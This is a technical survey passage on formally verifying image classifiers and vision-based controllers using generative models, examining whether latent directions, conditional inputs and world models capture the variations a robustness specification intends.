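# Whether latent directions in generative models capture the variations a robustness specification intends

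## What a latent-space robustness specification claims

Neural network verification seeks mathematical proof that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a stated set. Much of the work concerns image classifiers, and researchers most often try to prove robustness, meaning that the classifier keeps its answer when a picture changes in a way that ought not to matter. A short formula can completely describe some of these changes, such as faint noise or a shift in hue, but nobody has a workable formula for a face turning to one side or rain starting to fall. Since about 2019, researchers have therefore used a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, instead of a formula. They pick a region of the model's input space and try to prove the property for every image the model produces from that region. How far such a proof applies to real faces and real rain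 depends on whether the generated images show the change the researchers intended.

### A network, an input set and an output condition

A verification problem consists of a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, write the property as f[X] ⊆ Y, meaning that f maps every input in X to an output in Y. If f is a classifier and we start from one photograph of a stop sign, X might contain every image that differs from the photograph by at most 1% at each pixel, and Y every output in which "stop sign" has the highest score.

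A verifier is a program that takes f, X and Y and tries to determine whether f maps every member of X into Y. It may return a certificate, which is a proof that the property holds on all of X, or a counterexample, which is a member of X whose output falls outside Y. Often it runs out of time and returns neither. The field's yearly competition awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for no answer, and it deducts 150 for an incorrect result (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

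Testing many inputs cannot replace a proof, because X is usually infinite. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of rotating an image through a million evenly spaced angles between 0 and 90 degrees without fooling the classifier. Some angle between 30 and 30.00009 degrees could still fool it. A verifier instead computes with ranges. If each input pixel lies in a known range, arithmetic gives a range for each unit in the first layer, then in the next, and so on to the output. These ranges can be wider than the true ones but never narrower, so a proof that uses them is sound, while a failed attempt may only mean that they were too wide. The usual remedy is to split X into pieces and attempt a proof for each.

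### Changes that a formula describes

The standard input set is a ball in pixel space, meaning all images within a distance ε of a given one, often measured as the largest change at any single pixel. This works well for noise but badly for visible changes, because a modest shift in hue can alter many pixels by a large amount, and a ball big enough to include the shifted image also includes many other images.

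Semantify-NN, a tool by Mohapatra and colleagues, writes the change as a function and attaches it to the front of the network. For brightness and contrast, each pixel value x becomes min(max((1 + c)·x + b, 0), 1), where b is the brightness shift and c the contrast shift. Ordinary network units can compute this expression exactly, so it becomes one more layer, and the verifier works over two numbers, b and c, instead of thousands of pixels. Hue, saturation and lightness get similar layers. Planar rotation does too, but it is a much less well-behaved function, so the verifier has to split the range of angles very finely.

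For one network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, translating a hue shift into pixel ranges certified an average of about 0.2 degrees of the colour wheel. Adding the layers and cutting the range into parts raised this to about 58 degrees. A grid search found failures at about 87 degrees on average, so the true average limit lies between 58 and 87 degrees. Rotation results vary more. One network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, was certified up to 46 degrees on average, with failures found at 51. A CIFAR-10 network was certified up to 11 degrees on average, with failures found at 31.

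These formulas leave little room to argue about what X means. Someone who asks for rotations up to 10 degrees gets exactly that, apart from small conventions such as how to fill the corners that a rotation leaves empty.

### Where the formula runs out

Rotating a photograph in its own plane moves existing pixels, but turning a head uncovers an ear that the camera never saw and moves the shadows on the face. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) lists facial features and weather among the changes that have no tractable closed-form description. Whole scenes are also hard to describe. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) seeks guarantees for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera, and notes that a direct specification would have to define all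 images in pixel space that look like a runway. Three years later, *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) still reported no established method for mathematically modelling the images that a deployed system might meet.

Verifying everything between two real photographs, one of each profile, does not work in pixel space, because the midpoint between a face and its mirror image is a double exposure that shows no head at any angle. Mirman and colleagues point out that every convex set containing both photographs also contains that midpoint (a set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its members). Mohapatra and colleagues prove a related result about the large family of verifiers that bound a network with linear functions. Whenever such a verifier certifies a set of images in a single pass, it also certifies the set's convex hull. For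 rotations, the hull can include images of a different class, and then such a verifier cannot certify the rotations in a single pass, however good the network is.

A generator is a trained network G that turns a vector of numbers z, the latent vector, into an image G(z). It may be part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), where it is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its images from real ones. It may also be the decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress and rebuild images, or a diffusion sampler, which produces an image by removing noise step by step. The space of all vectors z is the latent space. In a good generator, nearby vectors give similar, plausible images, so a straight line in latent space can trace a curved path through pixel space from one photograph to another, as when a head turns.

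Verification can then treat the generator G and the classifier f as a single network f∘G, which takes a latent vector as input and passes G's output to f. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Fijalkow and Gupta, 2019) is an early statement of this approach. Its goal is a classifier that is right on every real image of a category and on every perturbation of those images, and it uses the generator to represent the real images. Its definition gives each class c its own generator G_c and draws z at random from a Gaussian distribution. The classifier is (ε, δ)-robust if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it assigns G_c(z′) to c for every z′ within ε of z.

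The condition on every z′ is an ordinary verification problem for f∘G_c. Repeating this check for 10,000 random draws of z estimates the probability to within about one percentage point. In 2019 this was too slow to be practical. A single check on a medium-sized network took between dozens of seconds and a few minutes, and Fijalkow and Gupta needed tens of thousands, so they searched for counterexamples instead and found them in under a minute. The following year, Mirman and colleagues reported the first certificates for visible changes of this kind, including one for a classifier that detects baldness as the head turns.

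### Segments, intervals and balls

A latent-space specification requires f to give an acceptable output on G(z) for every z in a stated latent set, which usually has one of three shapes.

A segment joins two latent points a and b and contains every a + α(b − a) with α between 0 and 1. Mirman and colleagues obtain the endpoints by encoding a photograph of a head and its mirror image, expecting the points between them to decode to the head at intermediate angles. Their verifier uses the fact that many kinds of network layer map a chain of line segments to another chain of line segments.

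An interval varies one coordinate of z between two limits and holds the others fixed. If several coordinates vary, the interval becomes a box. These sets make sense when the coordinates that vary have known meanings. Katz and colleagues trained a GAN to take an aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error as inputs, alongside two unlabelled latent variables, so they could write the set in metres and degrees. They divided the range of positions and headings into 16,384 cells, each roughly 17 centimetres by half a degree, and bounded the controller's steering over each cell.

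A ball contains every latent vector within a radius r of a starting point. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) uses one to compare ordinary classifiers with classifiers that first predict human-readable concepts. It applies randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to the latent vector many times, classifies each resulting image, and takes the most frequent answer. A known theorem then gives a radius within which that answer cannot change. This guarantee holds with a stated statistical confidence and covers only the majority vote, not a single run of the original classifier.

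Anyone who chooses a segment or a labelled interval has committed to a view of what changes along it. A ball involves no such view, which makes it easy to write down and hard to interpret, since every attribute the generator can vary may vary inside it. (An attribute is one nameable property of an image, such as pose or lighting.)

### Two claims behind one verdict

Let the encoded set be the images that G produces from the latent set, and the intended set be the real images that the author wants to cover, such as this person's face at every angle up to 30 degrees. A "proven" result from a verifier is a claim that f behaves acceptably on the encoded set. The author also claims, usually implicitly, that the encoded set matches the intended set.

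The verifier's claim is the safer of the two, but rounding can undermine it. Specifications state exact constraints, while verifiers and networks compute with finite precision. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that missed the input constraints by a small tolerance, which effectively enlarged the input set. One tool could therefore correctly prove a property while another "refuted" it with a point just outside the original set. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input. Borderline cases remain, but organisers can inspect them and fix a rule.

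No comparable rule exists for the author's claim. Katz and colleagues concede that their guarantees are "only as strong as the expressiveness of the generative model". *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) extends this objection to verification in general, arguing that a proof that a model works on all images in a target population needs a specification of that population, which nobody has. The objection is strongest against broad guarantees. A specification about one face and one attribute requires much less, but it still needs some evidence that the decoded images are the right ones. Yang and colleagues use pairs of text prompts instead of a generator to describe changes, and they face the same difficulty. Their certificates are conditional on the prompts capturing the change, and because semantic variation has no standard quantitative ground truth, they judge the match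 partly by looking at pictures.

The choice of generator can change the verdict considerably. Fijalkow and Gupta measured classifiers' accuracy on generated digits. One small classifier scored 99.79% on the ordinary MNIST test set and 98.89% on images from a GAN trained on ordinary digits. On images from a GAN whose training data also included rotated, sheared and shifted digits, it scored 92.82%. When they trained two GANs by the same procedure on separate halves of a larger digit set, the scores hardly differed. In this small experiment, then, the kinds of digits in the training data mattered more than the particular sample used.

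The encoded set can go wrong in two ways, with different consequences. An omission is an image in the intended set that the encoded set lacks. The certificate does not cover that image, so claiming that it covers the whole intended set is too strong. Katz and colleagues encountered this problem when they needed a generator small enough for their verifier. They trained one candidate in the usual adversarial way, and it produced only views from between the painted dashes of the runway's centreline. A proof built on that candidate would have left out every view that contains a dash, so they replaced it with one that copied the outputs of a larger GAN. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) calls the property the first candidate lacked "necessary subset", which means that the learned set must not miss perturbed data.

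An excess is an image in the encoded set that does not belong to the intended set. If the encoded set also contains every intended image, a certificate remains valid for the intended set. However, a counterexample may be an excess, in which case it does not show that the network fails on an intended image. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives an extreme example, in which a property had to hold over all possible pixel inputs. The counterexamples were often random noise, and they became recognisable digits only after an autoencoder restricted the inputs. A network may also be correct on every intended image and still get no certificate because it fails on an excess.

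Narrowing a latent range to remove unrealistic images can also remove realistic ones. Katz and colleagues found that their generator produced artifacts near the edge of its latent range, so they shrank the range of each latent variable from ±1 to ±0.8. To check whether this had excluded some real runway images, they measured how close the remaining generated images came to the training images, and found no significant loss.

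That measurement was also necessary because a generator will almost never reproduce a real photograph exactly. Taken literally, the specification therefore omits nearly every intended image. In practice, authors accept a generated image that is close to the real one, which assumes that f treats the two alike. The certificate does not cover this assumption.

### A toy generator

To illustrate these definitions, suppose a generator G has only two latent coordinates and draws a handwritten 7. The digit's rotation is 10·z₁ degrees and its stroke thickness is 2 + 0.5·z₂ pixels, so z = (0, 0) gives an upright 7 with a two-pixel stroke. The specification's author wants the classifier to answer "7" for every rotation from 0 to 10 degrees at a thickness of 2 pixels.

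The correct latent set is the interval from 0 to 1 on z₁, with z₂ held at 0. But in a real generator the author does not know the formulas and has to estimate a latent direction, a unit vector along which to move z. Suppose the estimate is u = (0.8, 0.6). A step of length t along u gives a rotation of 8t degrees and a thickness of 2 + 0.3t pixels. Covering the full 10 degrees requires t = 10/8 = 1.25, which also thickens the stroke by 0.375 pixels. Researchers call it entanglement when movement along one direction changes several attributes. The table also includes a ball, here a disc of radius 1 around the starting point.

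| Latent set | Rotation | Thickness | Omission | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| z₁ from 0 to 1, z₂ = 0 | 0 to 10° | 2 px | none | none |
| 0 to 1.25 along u | 0 to 10° | 2 to 2.375 px, rising with the angle | every intended image except the upright 7 | every encoded image except the upright 7 |
| disc of radius 1 | −10 to 10° | 1.5 to 2.5 px | none | all other thicknesses, and all rotations below 0° |

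The segment along u covers the right range of angles but shares only one image with the intended set. Suppose a classifier fails on any 7 rotated by 8 degrees or more with a stroke thinner than 2.2 pixels. Along u, the stroke is already 2.3 pixels thick when the rotation reaches 8 degrees at t = 1, so the segment never enters the failing region and a verifier will certify it. Yet the classifier gets the intended image at 9 degrees and 2 pixels wrong. Now suppose a different classifier fails whenever the stroke is thicker than 2.3 pixels, whatever the angle. It classifies every intended image correctly, but a verifier will return a counterexample on the segment at some t above 1, which looks like a failure at rotations beyond 8 degrees.

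Both results depend on what the author intended. If the author wanted 7s at every thickness from 2 to 2.4 pixels, every image on the segment would belong to the intended set, so there would be no excess. The segment would still omit some intended images, because it pairs each angle with only one thickness.

### What has to hold

A segment or interval represents an intended change only if the generator meets several conditions along it. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) gives two requirements for the latent space, independence and continuity, which roughly correspond to the first two conditions below. The author's claim also depends on the other conditions.

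- Only the intended attribute changes. The direction u fails here, because it thickens the stroke as it turns the digit.
- The attribute changes in order, without jumps or reversals. If the rotation rose to 14 degrees and fell back to 10 by the end of the interval, the two endpoints would look correct while the middle contained excess. Fijalkow and Gupta tested something close to this by taking a random walk through latent space and watching the digits, which mostly changed gradually.
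- The amount of change is known. Katz and colleagues could specify metres and degrees because they had trained the generator on images labelled with both. Many attributes lack any such unit: Yang and colleagues remark that there is no objective scale for how big "big" is. An author who cannot convert a step of 1.25 into 10 degrees cannot tell whether the set is too short or too long.
- The set spans the whole intended range, and the generator can actually produce it. The runway generator learned from 10,000 simulator images of one 200-metre stretch, and its authors left other weather and other times of day to future work. Widening the latent interval would not supply them.
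- The correct label stays the same throughout. The output condition requires the answer "7" at every point, which is reasonable only if every decoded image still shows a 7.

Fijalkow and Gupta checked the last condition directly in a small study. They showed 100 generated digits to five people, who all rated 63 as near-perfect and correctly identified 96. The other four were rubbish or misidentified. A classifier that fails on those four may be no worse than the people were, so Fijalkow and Gupta suggested asking for 96% against this generator to match human perception.

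## Choosing the generator: what labels and measurements add

The toy generator had one coordinate for rotation and one for stroke thickness by definition. But a GAN or VAE trained only on images learns to turn random latent vectors into plausible pictures, and it can do this without giving any single coordinate a meaning that a person would recognise. A specification author can search such a generator for a useful direction after training, or choose a generator whose inputs already have a known meaning, such as distance in metres from a painted line. The second option requires labels or measurements for the training images, so it helps to know what a generator can learn from images alone.

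### Images alone leave the axes free

Suppose z₁ and z₂ in the toy generator G are independent draws from a standard Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The rotation is 10·z₁ degrees and the thickness is 2 + 0.5·z₂ pixels. In a large batch of generated 7s, rotation then has a standard deviation of 10 degrees, thickness has a standard deviation of 0.5 pixels, and the two are unrelated.

Now take another generator, G′, which receives a vector w, turns it by 45 degrees and passes the result to G:

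z₁ = (w₁ − w₂)/√2 and z₂ = (w₁ + w₂)/√2.

In terms of w, the rotation is 7.07·(w₁ − w₂) degrees and the thickness is 2 + 0.354·(w₁ + w₂) pixels. The density of two independent standard Gaussians depends only on the distance from the origin, so turning the plane does not change it, and G′ produces every picture as often as G does. Samples from the two generators therefore fit the training images equally well. But changing either coordinate of w changes both rotation and thickness. An author who raises w₁ from 0 to 1.41 to get 10 degrees of rotation also thickens the stroke by half a pixel.

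Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general version of this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Informally, a representation is disentangled if each of its coordinates follows one underlying attribute. Their theorem states that, for any latent distribution with at least two independent coordinates, infinitely many invertible maps f from the latent space to itself leave the distribution of z unchanged while making every component of f(z) depend on every component of z almost everywhere. If a method learns a representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to z, the same images could have come from a generator whose latent vector is f(z), and the representation is completely entangled with respect to f(z). The method uses only the images, so it cannot tell the two generators apart.

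The theorem does not need the Gaussian's symmetry, which only makes the argument easier to picture. Two coordinates that are uniform between −1 and 1 fill a square, which a 45-degree turn does not map to itself. But one can stretch each coordinate into a Gaussian, turn the plane, and squeeze the coordinates back into the square.

The theorem covers arbitrary generators, but a real generator's network design, training penalty or training images may favour axes that people find meaningful. Researchers call these built-in preferences inductive biases, and Locatello and colleagues conclude that a method needs them for both the model and the data. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) repeats the theorem and this conclusion.

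Locatello and colleagues tested whether the methods of the time had useful biases. They took six methods, all of them VAEs with an extra training penalty meant to encourage disentanglement, and trained each at six penalty strengths with 50 random seeds on seven data sets, for a total of 12,600 models. The data sets contained simple images, such as shapes, cars and toys, whose true attributes were on record. The random seed and the penalty strength seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no way to pick out the good models without labels, even when they reused settings that had worked on another data set.

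Those experiments used VAEs with ten latent coordinates, so the scores are out of date, but the difficulty they expose still matters to anyone who writes specifications. Two copies of a generator, trained by the same recipe with different seeds, may mix the attributes differently, so a specification writer has to repeat any check of an axis for each new copy. The experiments also bear on the common practice of encoding a photograph to get a starting point, which normally uses the encoder's mean vector. The penalties made randomly sampled latent vectors uncorrelated, but the coordinates of the mean vectors generally became more dependent on each other as the penalty grew.

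### Attributes that occur together

Both the toy example and the theorem assume that the underlying attributes vary independently, but in real collections they often do not. Snow comes with low winter light, and photographs taken from the side may show a different selection of people from portraits taken head-on.

Suppose that people who slant their 7s also press harder, so that rotation and thickness have a correlation of 0.8 in the training images. A generator with independent coordinates, one for pure rotation and one for pure thickness, would produce 7s in which the two attributes are unrelated. Its output would not match the training images. This generator does match them:

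rotation = 10·z₁ degrees, thickness = 2 + 0.5·(0.8·z₁ + 0.6·z₂) pixels.

Moving z₁ from 0 to 1 turns the digit by 10 degrees and thickens the stroke by 0.4 pixels. This latent space also contains an image with 10 degrees of rotation and a 2-pixel stroke, at z = (1, −1.33), but that point is far from the z₁ axis that the author would naturally follow.

When two attributes are correlated, a penalty that pushes the latent coordinates towards independence makes it harder to avoid a coordinate that changes both. If the coordinates are independent, at least one of them has to change both attributes. An author can separate the attributes only with further information, such as labels for both or a training set designed to vary one while holding the other fixed.

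### Class information in the style code

Some generators divide the latent vector into a content code, which should determine the class of the image, and a style code, which should hold everything else. A robustness specification could then fix the content code at "7", let the style code range over a ball, and require the classifier to output "7" throughout. This works only if the style code contains no information about the class.

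The usual evidence that style codes are independent of class is that, pooled over a whole data set, they look like a standard Gaussian. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (Bach, Nguyen Hong and Do, 2026) proves that this evidence cannot establish independence. In the simplest case, a one-number style code follows a standard Gaussian exactly, but every positive value belongs to a 7 and every negative value to a 1, so the sign determines the class. No measurement on the pooled codes can detect this dependence, because it appears only when the codes are compared between classes.

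To look for such leaks in trained models, they used a linear probe, a very simple classifier trained to predict the label from the latent vector. On MNIST, where guessing is right 10% of the time, the probe recovered the digit 73.9% of the time from a β-TCVAE and 75.9% from a FactorVAE. Both methods penalise dependence between latent coordinates and were in the 2018 study. The probe recovered the digit 87.4% of the time from a plain VAE.

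These scores do not show that an attempt to separate content from style failed. The β-TCVAE and the FactorVAE each have a 64-dimensional latent vector, and Bach and colleagues describe no separate content code in either model. If that vector alone must be enough to reconstruct a digit, it has to record which digit it is. The scores do confirm that independence between coordinates differs from independence from the label. Each score comes from a single training run, which further weakens the evidence.

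The main model in the same audit is more informative because it has both a content code and a style code. Bach and colleagues trained it with class labels and a 128-dimensional style code, and the probe predicted the digit from the style code with 100% accuracy. When they combined the content code of one real image with the style code of another from a different class, a separately trained classifier assigned the result to the second image's class in 96.5% of cases. When they specified a digit and drew the style code at random, the generated image showed that digit only 16% of the time.

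If a latent-space specification had used this generator, most images in its set for "any style of 3" would have been other digits. A verifier would quickly have returned a counterexample in which the classifier correctly recognised an 8.

The remedies reduced the leak but did not eliminate it. Matching the style codes to a Gaussian separately within each class lowered the probe score to 42.6%. Gradient reversal, which trains the encoder to defeat a classifier that tries to read the label, lowered it to 21%. Several older methods designed to separate content from style gave probe scores between 15% and 50% across MNIST and CIFAR-10. Drawing the style code from the requested class's own range raised the share of correct digits on MNIST from 16% to 97%, but the same method reached only 41% on CIFAR-10. An author can run the probe on any finished generator with a modest set of labelled test images,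 which seems a small effort given how misleading the pooled statistics were.

The model had received labels throughout, so labels alone did not solve the problem. They shaped the content code, but the original training objective did not require the style code to exclude the same information.

### Measured quantities as inputs

A conditional generator takes a known quantity as an input, alongside the latent vector or in place of it. If every training image of a 7 has a recorded angle, we can give the generator "10 degrees" during training and compare its output with real 7s at 10 degrees. The 45-degree trick no longer works on that input, because a generator that mixed angle with thickness would produce the wrong images for the requested angles, and the comparison would detect this. The input also has a unit, so there is no need to convert latent distance into an amount of change.

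Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, used about the simplest possible version. The network under test estimates a car's distance from a lane marker using a forward camera. They collected 10,000 images in a driving simulator, each with the true distance and the car's yaw (its angle to the line), and reduced them to 16 × 16 pixels in black and white. They then trained a small decoder to produce the image from those two numbers, with no random input, so each pair of values gives exactly one image.

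A solver tested whether the estimate stays within 25 centimetres of the truth throughout each of 400 cells, which together cover a range of distances and angles. It proved this for 55% of the cells, found counterexamples in 14% and reached no answer for the rest. The computation took about 208 hours. Each counterexample is a distance and an angle, so an engineer can locate the failures without inspecting pictures. The failures occurred close to the marker at negative yaw and about three metres away at positive yaw.

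One picture per position is a severe restriction, since real paint wears away. In another experiment, Serrano and colleagues cut gaps of varying width into the painted line in some training images but left the gaps out of the measurements, so a conditional VAE had to represent them with one extra latent number. They had to limit the encoder's capacity to keep the viewpoint fixed while this number varied. This is presumably the same kind of leak that Bach and colleagues measured: an encoder with excess capacity can also store the distance and angle in the extra number, and the decoder can learn to use them from there. With the extra number included and a looser tolerance of 50 centimetres, the solver proved 37% of 242 cells and found counterexamples in 36%.

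### The taxiing aircraft

Katz and colleagues used the aircraft's measured position and heading to train a GAN. The discriminator, the network that learns to tell real images from generated ones, receives these values with each image. It could therefore learn to reject runway views that look real but do not match the position requested from the generator. The training states were a uniform sample of positions up to 11 metres either side of the centreline and headings up to 30 degrees either way.

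The generator's other two inputs are unmeasured, and each is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Katz and colleagues meant them to capture how the view changes as the aircraft moves along the runway, chiefly whether a dash of the centreline is visible. Nobody labelled them, so training determines which one controls the dash, or whether both do.

The measured inputs make it possible to verify the whole taxiing manoeuvre. Once the verifier has bounded the steering over a cell, the equations of motion give every cell that the aircraft could reach next. Repeating this step shows which starting cells could ever lead off the runway. Katz and colleagues proved that, for every image that the generator can produce, the aircraft stays on the runway and gets close to its centre within a few seconds. This calculation would not work with an unlabelled latent space, because there would be no way to tell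 which latent region the aircraft enters next.

Their measure of coverage also uses the known state. They take a real training image, hold the generator's position and heading at the values recorded for that image, and search the two unmeasured inputs for the closest generated picture. They search with an optimising verifier, so the distance does not depend on which pictures happen to be sampled. The distances over the whole training set show how well the generator reproduces real views. Because the state stays fixed, they also give some check on the labels. If the generator produced a 3-metre view when the input was 2 metres, the nearest picture would probably be far from the real one. The measure detects only real views that the generator misses, so a generator could score perfectly and still produce plenty of images that no runway camera would record.

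Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) note in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* that the earlier work shrank colour images of 200 × 360 pixels to greyscale images of 8 × 16, and they list this among the simplifications that made verification tractable. The controller takes the reduced image as its input, so the proof addresses the controller's actual task. But it gives little evidence about whether the same approach would work for a controller that needed to see fine details such as skid marks.

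### Labels for the action instead of the scene

Labels can also describe what a car should do rather than what an image shows. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) use such labels in SEVIN, the system presented in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*. They collected camera images and the matching control actions in a driving simulator and trained a VAE on the images. Its latent distribution is a mixture of Gaussians, which suits clustered data. They labeled each image's latent vector with its control action and built convex polytopes (flat-sided regions) around the vectors that share an action. A verifier checks that for every latent vector in the "left turn" region, the controller steers left on the decoded image.

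This makes the output condition easy to write, since every region comes with its correct answer. The inputs a region covers are less clear. A region for left turns may cover sharp and gentle bends, bright and dark scenes, and different stretches of road, but the author cannot tell from its shape which of these it contains in full. The region is also convex, so if two left-turn images lie on opposite sides of some images that call for driving straight on, the polytope around the left turns will contain those too. A counterexample found there would be an excess, because the controller would be right to go straight.

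For robustness, Parameshwaran and Wang add images with altered brightness, rotation, position and motion blur, retrain the VAE, and build new regions from the enlarged set. This probably reduces omissions, since the decoder has been trained on such changes. But it does not turn brightness into an axis. A proof over the enlarged region covers whatever mixture of alterations the decoder produces there, and someone writing a specification that needs a limit such as "up to 20% darker" cannot get it from the region. Simple changes like these have formulas, and a layer that computes the formula gives a much clearer limit.

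### When the judge and the generator trained together

An author who uses a measured input still has to check that the generator's output matches it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an edition of the annual competition that included this check as a verification task. One of its 25 benchmarks uses a conditional GAN to generate a camera view of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the generated image. The verifier has to prove that the estimate agrees with the request for every distance and every noise vector in a stated range, or find a counterexample.

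A proof that the judging network's estimates match the requested distances is stronger than a spot check because it covers the whole range, but what it establishes depends on the judging network. That network was trained alongside the generator, and the generator's training favoured pictures for which the network would estimate the requested distance. Their agreement is partly a result of this training. Suppose the generator draws cars that should be at 20 metres slightly too small, as if they were at 22, and the judging network has learned to estimate 20 metres for such pictures. The verifier would certify all of them, although the distance shown would be 10% too large.

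The judge's training on real labelled images makes a large shared error less likely, but it doesn't help where real images are scarce. A network trained separately, preferably on different images, would make a better judge. In the lane-marker work by Serrano and colleagues, the regressor was trained independently of the decoder, though on the same images. A proof that its estimate stays within 25 centimetres of the requested distance throughout a cell is therefore some evidence for both networks. When a cell fails, either network could be at fault.

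A new file format may make such checks easier to state. Ladner and colleagues explain that the competition's old specification language could not express linear arithmetic constraints or properties involving several networks. The 2026 version can express both, so an author should now be able to write directly that the estimate and the request differ by less than half a metre, and to name a generator and a separate judge in one specification.

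### Replacing noise with physical conditions

The weak point of a conditional GAN is its unmeasured noise inputs. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, object that a box of noise values corresponds to no clear range of conditions, so nobody can tell which conditions a proof over the box covers. They instead use a generator with no noise input, which takes the vehicle's state and a few physical quantities that they recorded during training, each with its own interval. They call it a stochastic world model. A world model is a network that learns to produce an environment's observations.

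In this design, the state passes through several layers that build up the image, so it determines the image's geometry. The physical quantities enter only near the output, in an operation that multiplies each channel of a feature map h by one number and adds another, (1 + γ(z))·h + β(z). Because the two numbers are the same at every pixel of a channel, the physical quantities can brighten, darken or recolour the scene but can hardly move an object. This hand-built restriction is an inductive bias of the kind the 2018 theorem shows is necessary. Its drawback is that some physical conditions do move things. A low sun lengthens shadows, for example, and this generator can only blend patterns that its earlier layers have already produced, though that may not matter much at 32 × 32 pixels.

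Akinwande and colleagues trained these models to reproduce simulator images pixel by pixel. Training took under a minute on one GPU. They compared the models with the earlier GANs on held-out images from two tasks, the taxiing aircraft and a car that must brake for an obstacle. The error in the table is the root mean square error, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Structural similarity is 1 for identical images.

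| Task | Generator | Parameters | Error | Structural similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxiing | GAN, simplified for verification | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | world model | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, greyscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| Braking, greyscale | world model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3,860,000 | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | world model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

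The taxiing comparison is the more convincing one, although its margin is smaller. The GAN there did worse even though it had learned from a larger model that saw all the held-out images during training, which should have helped it. The braking comparison favours the world models in several ways. The test images come from separate drives but from the same batch of simulated driving as the colour world model's training data, whereas the GANs' training data is unpublished and may look different. Akinwande and colleagues gave the colour world model the correct height of the sun for each test image but set the GAN's noise to the middle of its range. Searching for the GAN's best noise value, as Katz and colleagues did in their coverage measure, would have been fairer. The world models were also trained on nearly the same pixel measures that the test used, while a GAN is trained to produce plausible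 images. Together, these differences probably don't explain the whole gap of 0.823 to 0.489, but the world models' true advantage is likely smaller.

To verify the braking task, Akinwande and colleagues divided its starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and tried, for each cell, either to prove that the car always stops in time or to find a crash. For the greyscale version they used the existing GAN and resolved every cell, proving 6,536 safe and finding crashes in 3,464. The earlier method of Cai and colleagues had left 3,868 cells open. For the colour version they used their own world model, which produces better images than the GAN, and resolved about 82% of the cells, proving 4,677 safe and finding crashes in 3,498. They had not yet analysed nearly all of the remaining 1,825.

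Full braking slows the car at 7.93 metres per second squared, so a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 57 metres to stop. By this calculation, a crash is unavoidable from nearly a third of the starting states, whatever the controller does, so we can infer little about the network from the high number of crashes.

The network that Akinwande and colleagues verified in colour was also a less accurate substitute for the benchmark's original perception network. The original uses attention, for which verifiers still produce loose bounds, so they replaced it with a convolutional network. In a trial of 10 GPU-hours per network, they could verify 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. The attention network's distance errors averaged 17 centimetres, against 38 for the convolutional network.

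The colour model has one physical input, the height of the sun, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. A proof over that interval covers a clearly defined range of conditions, which is an improvement on a box of noise, but it leaves out fog and rain. The proof also lets the sun's height change at every step, twenty times a second, although the height stayed fixed during each training drive. This cannot make a proof wrong, but it can produce a crash that depends on unrealistic jumps in the sun's height.

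### The inputs nobody measured

A conditional generator with unmeasured inputs raises two further questions for the author, and neither has a good standard answer. One is how much of those inputs' range to include. The table gives the ranges that researchers used and the probability that a random draw would fall inside each. These probabilities are calculated, assuming that the lane-marker latent follows a standard Gaussian, as is usual for a VAE.

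| Generator | Measured inputs | Other inputs | Range in the proof | Share of random draws inside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lane marker, Serrano and colleagues | distance, yaw | 1 latent number | ±0.1 | about 8% |
| Taxiing GAN, Katz and colleagues | position, heading | 2 latent numbers | ±0.8 | 64% |
| Greyscale braking GAN, Cai and colleagues | distance | 4 latent numbers | ±0.01 | at most 1 in 100 million |

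The figure for the braking GAN holds whether its noise is standard Gaussian or uniform between −1 and 1. The share of draws is only a rough guide to visual variety, since a generator's images might change quickly near the centre of its latent space. But a range of ±0.01 probably gives nearly a single picture for each distance. If so, the complete result on the greyscale task covers every starting distance and speed in the grid but almost no variation in lighting or weather. Readers couldn't tell this from the number of resolved cells alone.

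The other question is whether unmeasured properties of the image stay fixed when a measured one changes. Suppose the toy generator now takes the rotation r as a measured input, along with two unmeasured inputs e₁ and e₂, which are independent standard Gaussians. The stroke is 2 + 0.5·e₁ pixels thick and the crossbar of the 7 is 6 + e₂ pixels long. A second generator does the same, but first turns the pair (e₁, e₂) by 9 degrees for every degree of r. The turned pair is still standard Gaussian at each value of r, so both generators produce the same 7s equally often at every rotation. A discriminator that sees one image and its angle at a time therefore cannot tell the generators apart.

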